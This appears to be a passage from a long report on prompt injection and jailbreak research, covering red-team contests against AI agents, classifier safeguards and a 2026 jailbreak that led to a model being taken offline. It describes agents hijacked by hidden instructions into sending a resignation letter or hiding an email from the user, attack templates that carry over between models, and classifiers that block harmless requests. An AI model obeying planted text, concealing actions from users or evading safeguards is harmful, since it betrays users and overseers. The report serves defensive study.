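4. The recruiter's sentence and the candidate's both look like instructions. If an approval is the likelier continuation, the model writes one.
5. The software acts on the approval, and the candidate gets an interview.

Developers label each part of the prompt to mark which text carries authority, and they train the model to give priority to the developer's and user's instructions. But the model processes the labels as tokens, like the rest of the prompt, and only its training makes it likely to respect them. Many successful attacks in Gray Swan's contests imitated these labels or the model's own reasoning, so that untrusted text appeared to come from a trusted source.

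Databases have a similar weakness that programmers know how to remove. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for, say, a name, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the input, so the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no such separation because, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'".

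An agent can output a request to use a tool, which the surrounding software then carries out. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration with the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent reads the email, follows the instructions, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

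### The 2025 contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on a month-long contest held in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents that ran on 22 models, without knowing which model was which.

Gray Swan wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a rule that contestants had to make the agent break. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and they had to make it reveal another patient's record. In another, the agent sold insulin under a legal limit of $35 a vial, and they had to get it to charge $350. AI judges judged each attack first, and experts from the British and American government institutes could settle appeals.

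Contestants made about 1.8 million attacks, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model repeatedly broke its rules, on every kind of behaviour the contest targeted.

In some of these attacks, the contestant played a dishonest user and argued with the agent directly, which is closer to a jailbreak than to a prompt injection. These direct attacks had an average success rate of 5.7%, compared with 27.1% for instructions planted in outside material. (Both rates are higher than the 3.4% figure, apparently because they count successes per user session, and a session can include several attacks.) The size of the gap suggests that developers had trained their models to resist manipulation by users more than instructions planted in documents.

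In a follow-up experiment, Gray Swan selected up to five high-quality successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 4,700 in all, and replayed them against 19 models. With a single attack, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the rate was close to 100% for most models, and within 100 attacks it was for nearly all of them. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

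This experiment measures how well models resist an attacker who already has a collection of working methods. That is a fair test in one respect, since attackers share their discoveries. But about 29 out of 30 attacks in the contest itself failed, so the result doesn't mean that nearly every attack succeeds.

### The 2026 contest

In 2026, Gray Swan published the results of a second contest in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Competing for $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. This time every attack was a hidden instruction. Some agents used specialised tools, for example for shopping or health care, some edited code, and some operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

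The contest also tested whether an attack could stay hidden. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one example, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails. An instruction in a marketing email makes the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees nothing wrong with the summary and misses the deadline. An accurate log of the agent's actions would reveal the problem, but these logs are long and few people read them.

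Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or on 3.2% of attempts, and all 13 models failed some of the time. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models included SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

The results exclude four scenarios from a preliminary round. Contestants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 remaining scenarios, but Opus 4.5 in only 13. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, and most models drew similar numbers of attackers. These facts reduce the concern that the contest favoured Anthropic, which proposed it and whose models did best.

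A model's general ability poorly predicted how well it resisted attacks, as in the British institute's comparison. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between attack success rates and scores on the science test GPQA, which could easily be due to chance (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Which company trained a model, and how, seemed to matter more than general ability.

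The researchers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. No attack that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. An attack that breaks the strongest model is therefore likely to work on many weaker ones. One contestant's template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

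These rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary user. Contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters around their models, and disabled step-by-step reasoning in most of the models. But contestants couldn't build up to the harmful action over several exchanges, which made attacks harder.

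### Why the contests' figures don't show a trend

Planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time in the 2025 contest and 3.2% in the 2026 one. The contests measured different things, so the lower rate doesn't establish an eightfold improvement in about a year.

| | 2025 contest | 2026 contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who attacks | A dishonest user, or an outsider who plants text | Only an outsider who plants text |
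| What counts as success | The agent breaks a rule | The agent does the harmful act and, in most scenarios, its reply conceals it |
| Room to manoeuvre | Attacks can run over several messages | One planted text and one turn by the agent |
| Main success rate | Successes per user session | Successes per attempt |
| Replayed attacks | Share of scenarios broken within 1, 10 or 100 tries | Share of single attacks that work |

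The concealment rule alone makes a large difference. In the 2026 contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action on roughly 16% of attempts, about twice its official rate of 8.5%. The scenarios, models and contestants also changed between contests. Comparisons between models within one contest are more reliable, although contestants still chose where to spend their effort.

The replay experiments show some evidence of progress. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the same attacks on two generations of Google's model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. However, contestants had not been able to attack Gemini 3 Pro directly, so it faced only attacks they had designed for other models.

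### What repeated tries add up to

Even the lowest rate in the 2026 contest could be too high for a user whose agent reads thousands of messages. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated jailbreak attempts. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Tries | Chance of success at 0.5% a try | Chance of success at 8.5% a try |
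| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The difference between the best and worst models shrinks as the attacker keeps trying. A single try is 17 times as likely to succeed against the worst model as against the best, but after 200 tries the attacker would probably succeed against either.

Real tries are not independent, though, so the formula can be far off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that especially strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark got through 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula gives 38% for ten tries, which is close, but 99% for 100. For the later Claude Opus 4.6, working through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% on one try and 78.6% by the 200th. The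 formula predicts that the rate would pass 78.6% on the eighth try.

The main reason is probably that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose a model is immune in half of all scenarios and fails 1% of the time in the rest. Its average failure rate is 0.5%, the same as Opus 4.5's. But 200 tries per scenario would break only about 43% of scenarios, rather than the 63% expected if all were equally hard, because no number of tries helps in the immune half.

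The contest results for Opus 4.5 fit this pattern. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts against it, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. At a success rate of 0.5% per attempt, the formula gives about 30 of the 37 scenarios broken, but contestants broke 13.

Attackers also learn from their failures. In the 2026 contest, successes against several models came faster after the first few thousand attempts, possibly because contestants had found a good strategy and reused it. For most of the contest, though, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas.

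The 0.5% rate no longer describes the risk once somebody has found a working attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker could use hundreds of tries to develop a hidden instruction on their own copy of an agent, then send that instruction to thousands of people who use the same agent. It would work less often than in the rerun because those people's inboxes and tasks would differ from the attacker's, but the contest didn't measure how much less often.

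### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way programmers can prevent SQL injection. He lists three common defences: detecting suspicious text, training models to put real instructions first, and marking outside material as data. He argues that all three try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one. He is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, because there are endless ways to reword an attack. He also warns buyers about any product said to "stop" prompt injection.

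OpenAI reached a similar conclusion two weeks later, when it announced better defences for Atlas. It wrote that prompt injection, much like scams that target people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The admission is somewhat more credible because OpenAI had a browser agent to promote.

OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do. It trained a language model to write injections, rewarding it when they succeeded. This automated attacker can test a draft on a simulated agent, read the agent's private reasoning, and revise the draft. It found the resignation attack, as well as strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. OpenAI then trained the browser agent to resist these attacks. This should make new attacks harder to find, but OpenAI acknowledges that the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult.

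Neither argument is a proof. A model with no built-in boundary between instructions and data might still learn to keep the two separate so reliably that failures become very rare. Some results from 2026 suggested this was happening. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic tested browser agents running Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios and no attack succeeded.

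### Newer models and a stronger attacker

Anthropic published results for a still newer model, Claude Fable 5.1, in September 2026. On a benchmark of attacks that Gray Swan assembled in the first half of the year, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded against it 1.0% of the time. The figure was 4.8% for Opus 5 and 9.2% for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most other companies' models fell between 24% and 53%.

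The attacks in that benchmark don't change in response to the model. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. It therefore also uses Shade, an attacker from Gray Swan that refines its methods as it goes. In the coding tests, Shade had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks, and ran it on the same scenarios.

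The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios that Shade broke at least once. All three models used step-by-step reasoning. The last column shows the results with probes, which are monitors that inspect what an agent has fetched before the model acts on it.

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
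| Fable 5.1 | 9.3%, 31 of 40 | 56.9%, 38 of 40 | 12.8%, 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7%, 27 of 40 | 90.9%, 40 of 40 | 18.2%, 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.5%, 36 of 40 | 15.8%, 35 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 looked nearly immune until Gray Swan improved the attacker. Opus 5, the model that may have "solved" prompt injection in browsers, failed in every coding scenario, even with the probes on. These tests are severe, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios it would face, and few real attackers could practise like that or make 200 tries unnoticed. Still, the same models' failure rates rose from low to high when only the attacker changed, so a low rate is hard to interpret without knowing how good the attacker was.

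Fable 5.1, like Fable 5, passes some risky requests to an older model. In the stronger coding test, about 64% of requests went to Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Passing requests on was meant to stop people from using Fable for hacking, but it made it easier for hackers to attack Fable's users. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

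The zero is encouraging but doesn't show that Fable 5.1 would be immune without the classifier. The classifier sends requests that look like hacking to the older model, so Fable 5.1 may have received only the weaker attacks. Gray Swan also trained the earlier Shade against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on the new ones. If it did the same with the stronger version, Fable 5.1 has not yet been tested against an attacker trained against it.

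Fable 5.1 resisted attacks better in other kinds of work. When it operated a computer through its screen, Shade succeeded on two of 2,800 tries, one of them through the older model. In web browsing, attacks succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios without extra safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest set, which also checks actions before the agent takes them. But professional testers had developed the browser attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, so this was a static test for the newer model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so all of these figures describe the previous version.

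### Limiting the damage

Even if some injections always get through, developers can limit what a hijacked agent can do. David C recommends designing systems on the assumption that an attacker may gain control of every tool the model can use. The protection should come from ordinary software with fixed rules, because hidden text can't override those rules.

He quotes a principle from an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A job applicant has no right to send email from the recruiter's account or open other candidates' files, so a model reading the applicant's CV shouldn't be able to either. A hidden instruction could still win the applicant an undeserved interview, but it couldn't leak anyone's data. Dziemian and colleagues also call for designs that keep outside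 text from deciding what an agent does next. For example, the software could fix the list of steps before the agent opens any documents.

Fixed rules work best when the harmful action looks different from the agent's normal work. For example, a rule that an agent may email only people in the user's address book would stop an attack that OpenAI gives as a hypothetical example, in which a malicious email tells the agent to forward tax documents to a stranger. The rule probably wouldn't stop the resignation letter, since most people have their boss's address. It also wouldn't help with the hidden contract deadline, because an agent that sorts email has to be able to mark messages as read. Gray Swan deliberately chose harmful actions that were close to the agent's normal task, so many of them are hard to prevent by removing permissions.

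Developers can require the user's approval for actions like these. The agent in Atlas is designed to ask before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and a user who reads the request carefully would notice a resignation letter. OpenAI also advises people to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need, and to give it narrow tasks instead of letting it handle their email however it sees fit. Such limits can also contain an agent that oversteps without being attacked. But they make agents less useful, because much of an agent's appeal is that it can work unsupervised across a person's accounts. Neither contest compared agents with and without such limits, so the results can't show how much protection they would add.

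Monitoring can make repeated tries riskier for the attacker. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their methods, and that failed attempts to use a tool may give them away early. If each try has a 0.5% chance of success, catching an attacker after ten tries instead of 200 would cut their chance of success from about 63% to 5%. Monitoring doesn't work against attackers who practise on their own copy of the agent. David C suggests a language model may not be a good choice for systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

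## The bypass that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer in response to an order from the US Commerce Department. By all public accounts, a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 prompted the order. Testers had been jailbreaking leading models for years without any such consequence, and Fable 5 had some of the strongest protection on the market. Much of that protection came from classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers.

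### Training a classifier from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these programs. The method starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. In an example from Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

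A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for each category on the list. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples, and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains the classifiers on the results and a set of harmless requests. If a new danger appears, the company can edit the list and generate new training data.

The original system had one classifier for prompts and one for answers. After every token, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once that estimate passed a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers, such as help with chemistry homework.

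### The first version and the public challenge

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that worked on all ten. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this over two months, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, although nine contained such answers to more than six. No report contained fully detailed answers to more than five.

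Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success is of little use to a novice who needs help with every step of a long process. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step, so the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and an attacker who succeeds on one may find the next easier. An attacker could also fill some gaps from other sources.

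The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built an improved version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. Automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with these classifiers. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, too few to rule out chance. The classifiers also required 23.7% more computation. Humans spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the improved version, although people often quote those hours beside these figures.

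In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude guarded by classifiers online for a week and invited the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The participants had two advantages that criminals would lack: an automated grader told them whether an answer contained enough detail, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week despite the attacks. Still, the earlier prototype had withstood a similar amount of effort, so a few thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is weak evidence about what different people will find in a more usable system.

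### A cheaper second version

Further testing showed that the original design could miss disguised answers, because each classifier examined only one side of the conversation and such answers can look innocent without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange" classifier, which scores the answer together with the prompt. The paper also found that attacks using disguise made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science, but 49% under one such attack and 32% under another.

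The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the original pair, so the researchers put a lighter check in front of it. This first check screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Its false alarms use some computing time, but they don't produce refusals unless the exchange classifier also flags the text.

In the final design, the cheap check is a linear probe. A language model produces long lists of internal numbers as it processes text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests harmful content. Because the model has already computed the numbers, the probe costs almost nothing. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. For those,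 the system combined both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers, so the probe and the classifier are less likely to miss the same attacks.

The table compares the designs. A serious break is a single attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

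| Design | Serious breaks | Attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost (original pair = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pair | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final design, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, which is a large reduction. The gain in security is less certain. At the original pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, so there was about a 12% chance of seeing one or none even if security had not improved.

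Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Participants hadn't found one for the two-stage design without the probe either, but experts outside the programme found one for that design with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic also credits the final design with an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but those two figures come from different measurements. In the side-by-side comparison, the original pair refused 0.073% of queries, so the drop was about a third. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a working chemist may be refused far more often than the average of once in 2,000 queries.

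Later research found automated ways to bypass classifiers of this kind. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the result as a new era of easier jailbreak discovery.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

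Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should only get help with a harmless task in the margin, and would need a much better jailbreak to get help with a dangerous one.

The margin was wide enough to hinder professional testers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

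Before launch, government and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and Anthropic says none of them found a universal jailbreak. However, CNAS reports that, according to Fable 5's model card (the document describing its tests), Britain's AI Security Institute got a jailbreak working in single exchanges within hours and in longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic presumably judged that this jailbreak unlocked too few kinds of task to count as universal. If so, its strongest claim for Fable 5 depended partly on how it defined "universal".

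Researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026), Amazon reportedly shared its findings with the Trump administration, and the White House became worried about Chinese access to the model. RANE describes the jailbreak as giving access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic describes it as a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable 5 with its safeguards fully removed would be much the same as Mythos 5, so the two descriptions differ in how much of the protection they say the technique removed.

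CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken Fable 5, and that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). Its other models stayed available.

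A US official confirmed the order, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The government used its export-control powers, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model. They suit a worry about China better than a worry about jailbreaks in general, because an order against foreigners doesn't stop an American criminal who has the same jailbreak. In practice, though, the order took the model away from all users, including Americans.

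Anthropic sent safety staff to Washington for talks. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July after 19 days offline, at first only on platforms that Anthropic controls, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports. The model had a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases.

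### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Officials' letter to Anthropic gave no specific details about what alarmed them. Publicly, the administration described the problem only as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. On 26 June, CNAS wrote that the jailbreak's severity was still contested.

Anthropic's best evidence that the jailbreak was minor is that other models could do the same things without it. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration. So for these tasks, Amazon's technique would have given an attacker only what older models already offered.

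This is good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique could have produced. The flaws were easy enough for a small model to find, so finding them doesn't show whether the prompts would also have unlocked Fable 5's rarer skills on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of those skills, and the classifiers might well have stopped a more ambitious attempt. But an official with only Amazon's report and a few days to decide could reasonably have wanted someone to test that first.

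Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped start Microsoft's bug bounty programme, said the requests were ordinary defensive work. Anthropic similarly described the technique in its first statement as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Programmers do this every day, but an attacker looking for flaws could make the same request.

The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Security staff write such demonstrations to prove that a flaw is real. But Anthropic's detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block puts exploit development among the "high-risk" activities, which the company expects to block until it can better tell who is asking. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the demonstration appeared in its account of 30 June. Fable 5 did a type of task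 that its safeguards should have prevented, but the benefit to an attacker was trivial. Judging the failure by the type of task leads to a very different response than judging it by the benefit.

Anthropic also stressed that the jailbreak was narrow, meaning it unlocked one specific behaviour rather than a whole class. Narrowness is most reassuring for biological weapons, where a novice needs correct help with many steps. In cybersecurity, a single answer can cause serious harm if it reveals an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Anthropic's later proposal for grading jailbreaks therefore allows a higher grade for such a discovery, even if the technique behind it is narrow. According to Anthropic, Amazon's report contained no such discovery, though a narrow jailbreak could have produced one.

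Anthropic argued that if a narrow, potential jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would halt essentially all new releases by every leading company. The British results support this. The AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, yet the model was still on sale in June. A government could answer that a more capable model needs a stricter standard, because a jailbreak exposes whatever the model can do. But that argument is strongest for jailbreaks that unlock the model's special abilities, and there was no public evidence that this one did.

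Axios, in a passage quoted on Willison's blog, suggested that one solution was to make Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak, but added that this might not be achievable. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that it suspected perfect resistance was "not currently possible for any model provider", and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. By 30 June it had dropped the word "currently" and was saying that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the claim made its own failure look normal, but it had said much the same at launch, before there was a recall to contest.

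Anthropic says it aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to produce and to detect the ones that succeed, but it does not promise perfection. To help detect jailbreaks, it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it says has caused problems with customers. It also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

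### What the patch fixed and what it cost

The figure of over 99% applies to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic trained the new classifier to target that behaviour, so a high score is unsurprising and does not show how well the classifier stops variations designed to evade it. After OpenAI patched GPT-5.6 that summer, the AI Security Institute expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks, though both GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 withstood the test reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

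Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the patch. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Its announcement gives no figure for the increase, but even a small one matters. Suppose 100 of every million coding requests come from attackers. A classifier that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other requests would block about 5,000 harmless ones, or roughly 50 for each attacker it stops. Raising the false alarm rate to 0.6% would block about 1,000 more harmless requests, even if the classifier caught no more attackers.

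When Fable 5 blocks a request, it tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. This makes the patch less disruptive but also less useful, because Opus 4.8 is one of the models that Anthropic named as able to find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If Opus 4.8 answers the rerouted request, the user may get the same list of flaws from an older model. By Anthropic's own account, then, the patch prevented very little harm because there was very little to prevent. It did remove the behaviour that had alarmed officials, but it inconvenienced people who use Fable 5 for ordinary programming.

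The trade-off between safety and over-refusal can be improved. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had retrained a different classifier, the one that guards Fable 5 against biological misuse. Over several weeks, with advice from internal and external experts, it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. The retrained classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use biology research, but it allows a wider range of harmless work. Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better training data can reduce both. Retraining takes time, though, and a company whose newest product is offline has good reason to block too much at first and refine the classifier later.

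### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because there was no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported its publication on 3 July.

The draft covers cybersecurity only. It grades a jailbreak from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is supposed to be several times more serious than the last. CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. An assessor works through the following steps:

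1. Score the capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. If this is zero, stop and record CJS-0.
2. Score the breadth, or how many different tasks and targets the technique works on.
3. Score the ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Score the discoverability. A published technique gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work and stayed secret gets none.
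5. Add up the scores and convert the total into a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level if they think the formula understates the risk, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first step with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even if the model's output were identical, because every vulnerability scanner now detects the flaw.

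By this method, Amazon's technique would probably have rated CJS-0, at least for the outputs in the report, since other models could produce them too. Anthropic helped write the scale during the dispute, so this result isn't surprising, but the principle is sound. A jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing options does little harm, and officials who treat it as an emergency have less attention for the next one.

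However, the baseline includes other companies' models, so one developer's weak safeguards can lower the severity score of a jailbreak in another developer's model. Suppose three companies sell equally capable models that are all easy to jailbreak. Each jailbreak could score zero because the other two models offer the same help, even though the public would be safer if all three companies fixed the problem.

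CNAS proposed its own criteria a week before Anthropic published the draft, and wanted the government to apply them. They overlap a good deal.

| What an assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How dangerous is the help, compared with what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
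| How many people could get hold of it or reproduce it? | Discoverability, ease of weaponization | Diffusion |
| Does it work in long tasks by agents as well as single replies? | No separate score | Depth |

CNAS also recommended a permanent process, run by CAISI and the National Security Agency, to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on other companies' models. In June, Anthropic ran that last test itself and published the results after the order had taken effect. If the government had run the same test before the order, it would have known that older models could produce everything in the report. It might still have acted because it was concerned about what the technique could be used to do next.

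A scale is only useful if people report what they find. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls much more transparent than usual. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. But the programme doesn't pay for findings, and it doesn't cover chemical, biological or other kinds of jailbreak. According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

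On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks. The system is modelled on CVSS, the standard security teams use to score software flaws, and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely resemble criteria in Anthropic's July draft. The industry proposal doesn't bind the Commerce Department or any other government body that might want to take a model offline.

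## Two models that withstood a common set of attacks

The severity scales that companies drafted in 2026 grade jailbreaks that have already been found, so they don't show which models are hardest to jailbreak. Test results were also hard to compare, because testers had mostly attacked different models in different ways. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks against leading models from four companies. It found many universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the best public evidence against the claim that every model has a universal jailbreak.

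Both models that withstood the attacks were very new when FAR.AI tested them in the week of 13 July. Fable 5 had returned about two weeks earlier, after being withdrawn. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a preview that it limited to trusted partners at the US government's request.

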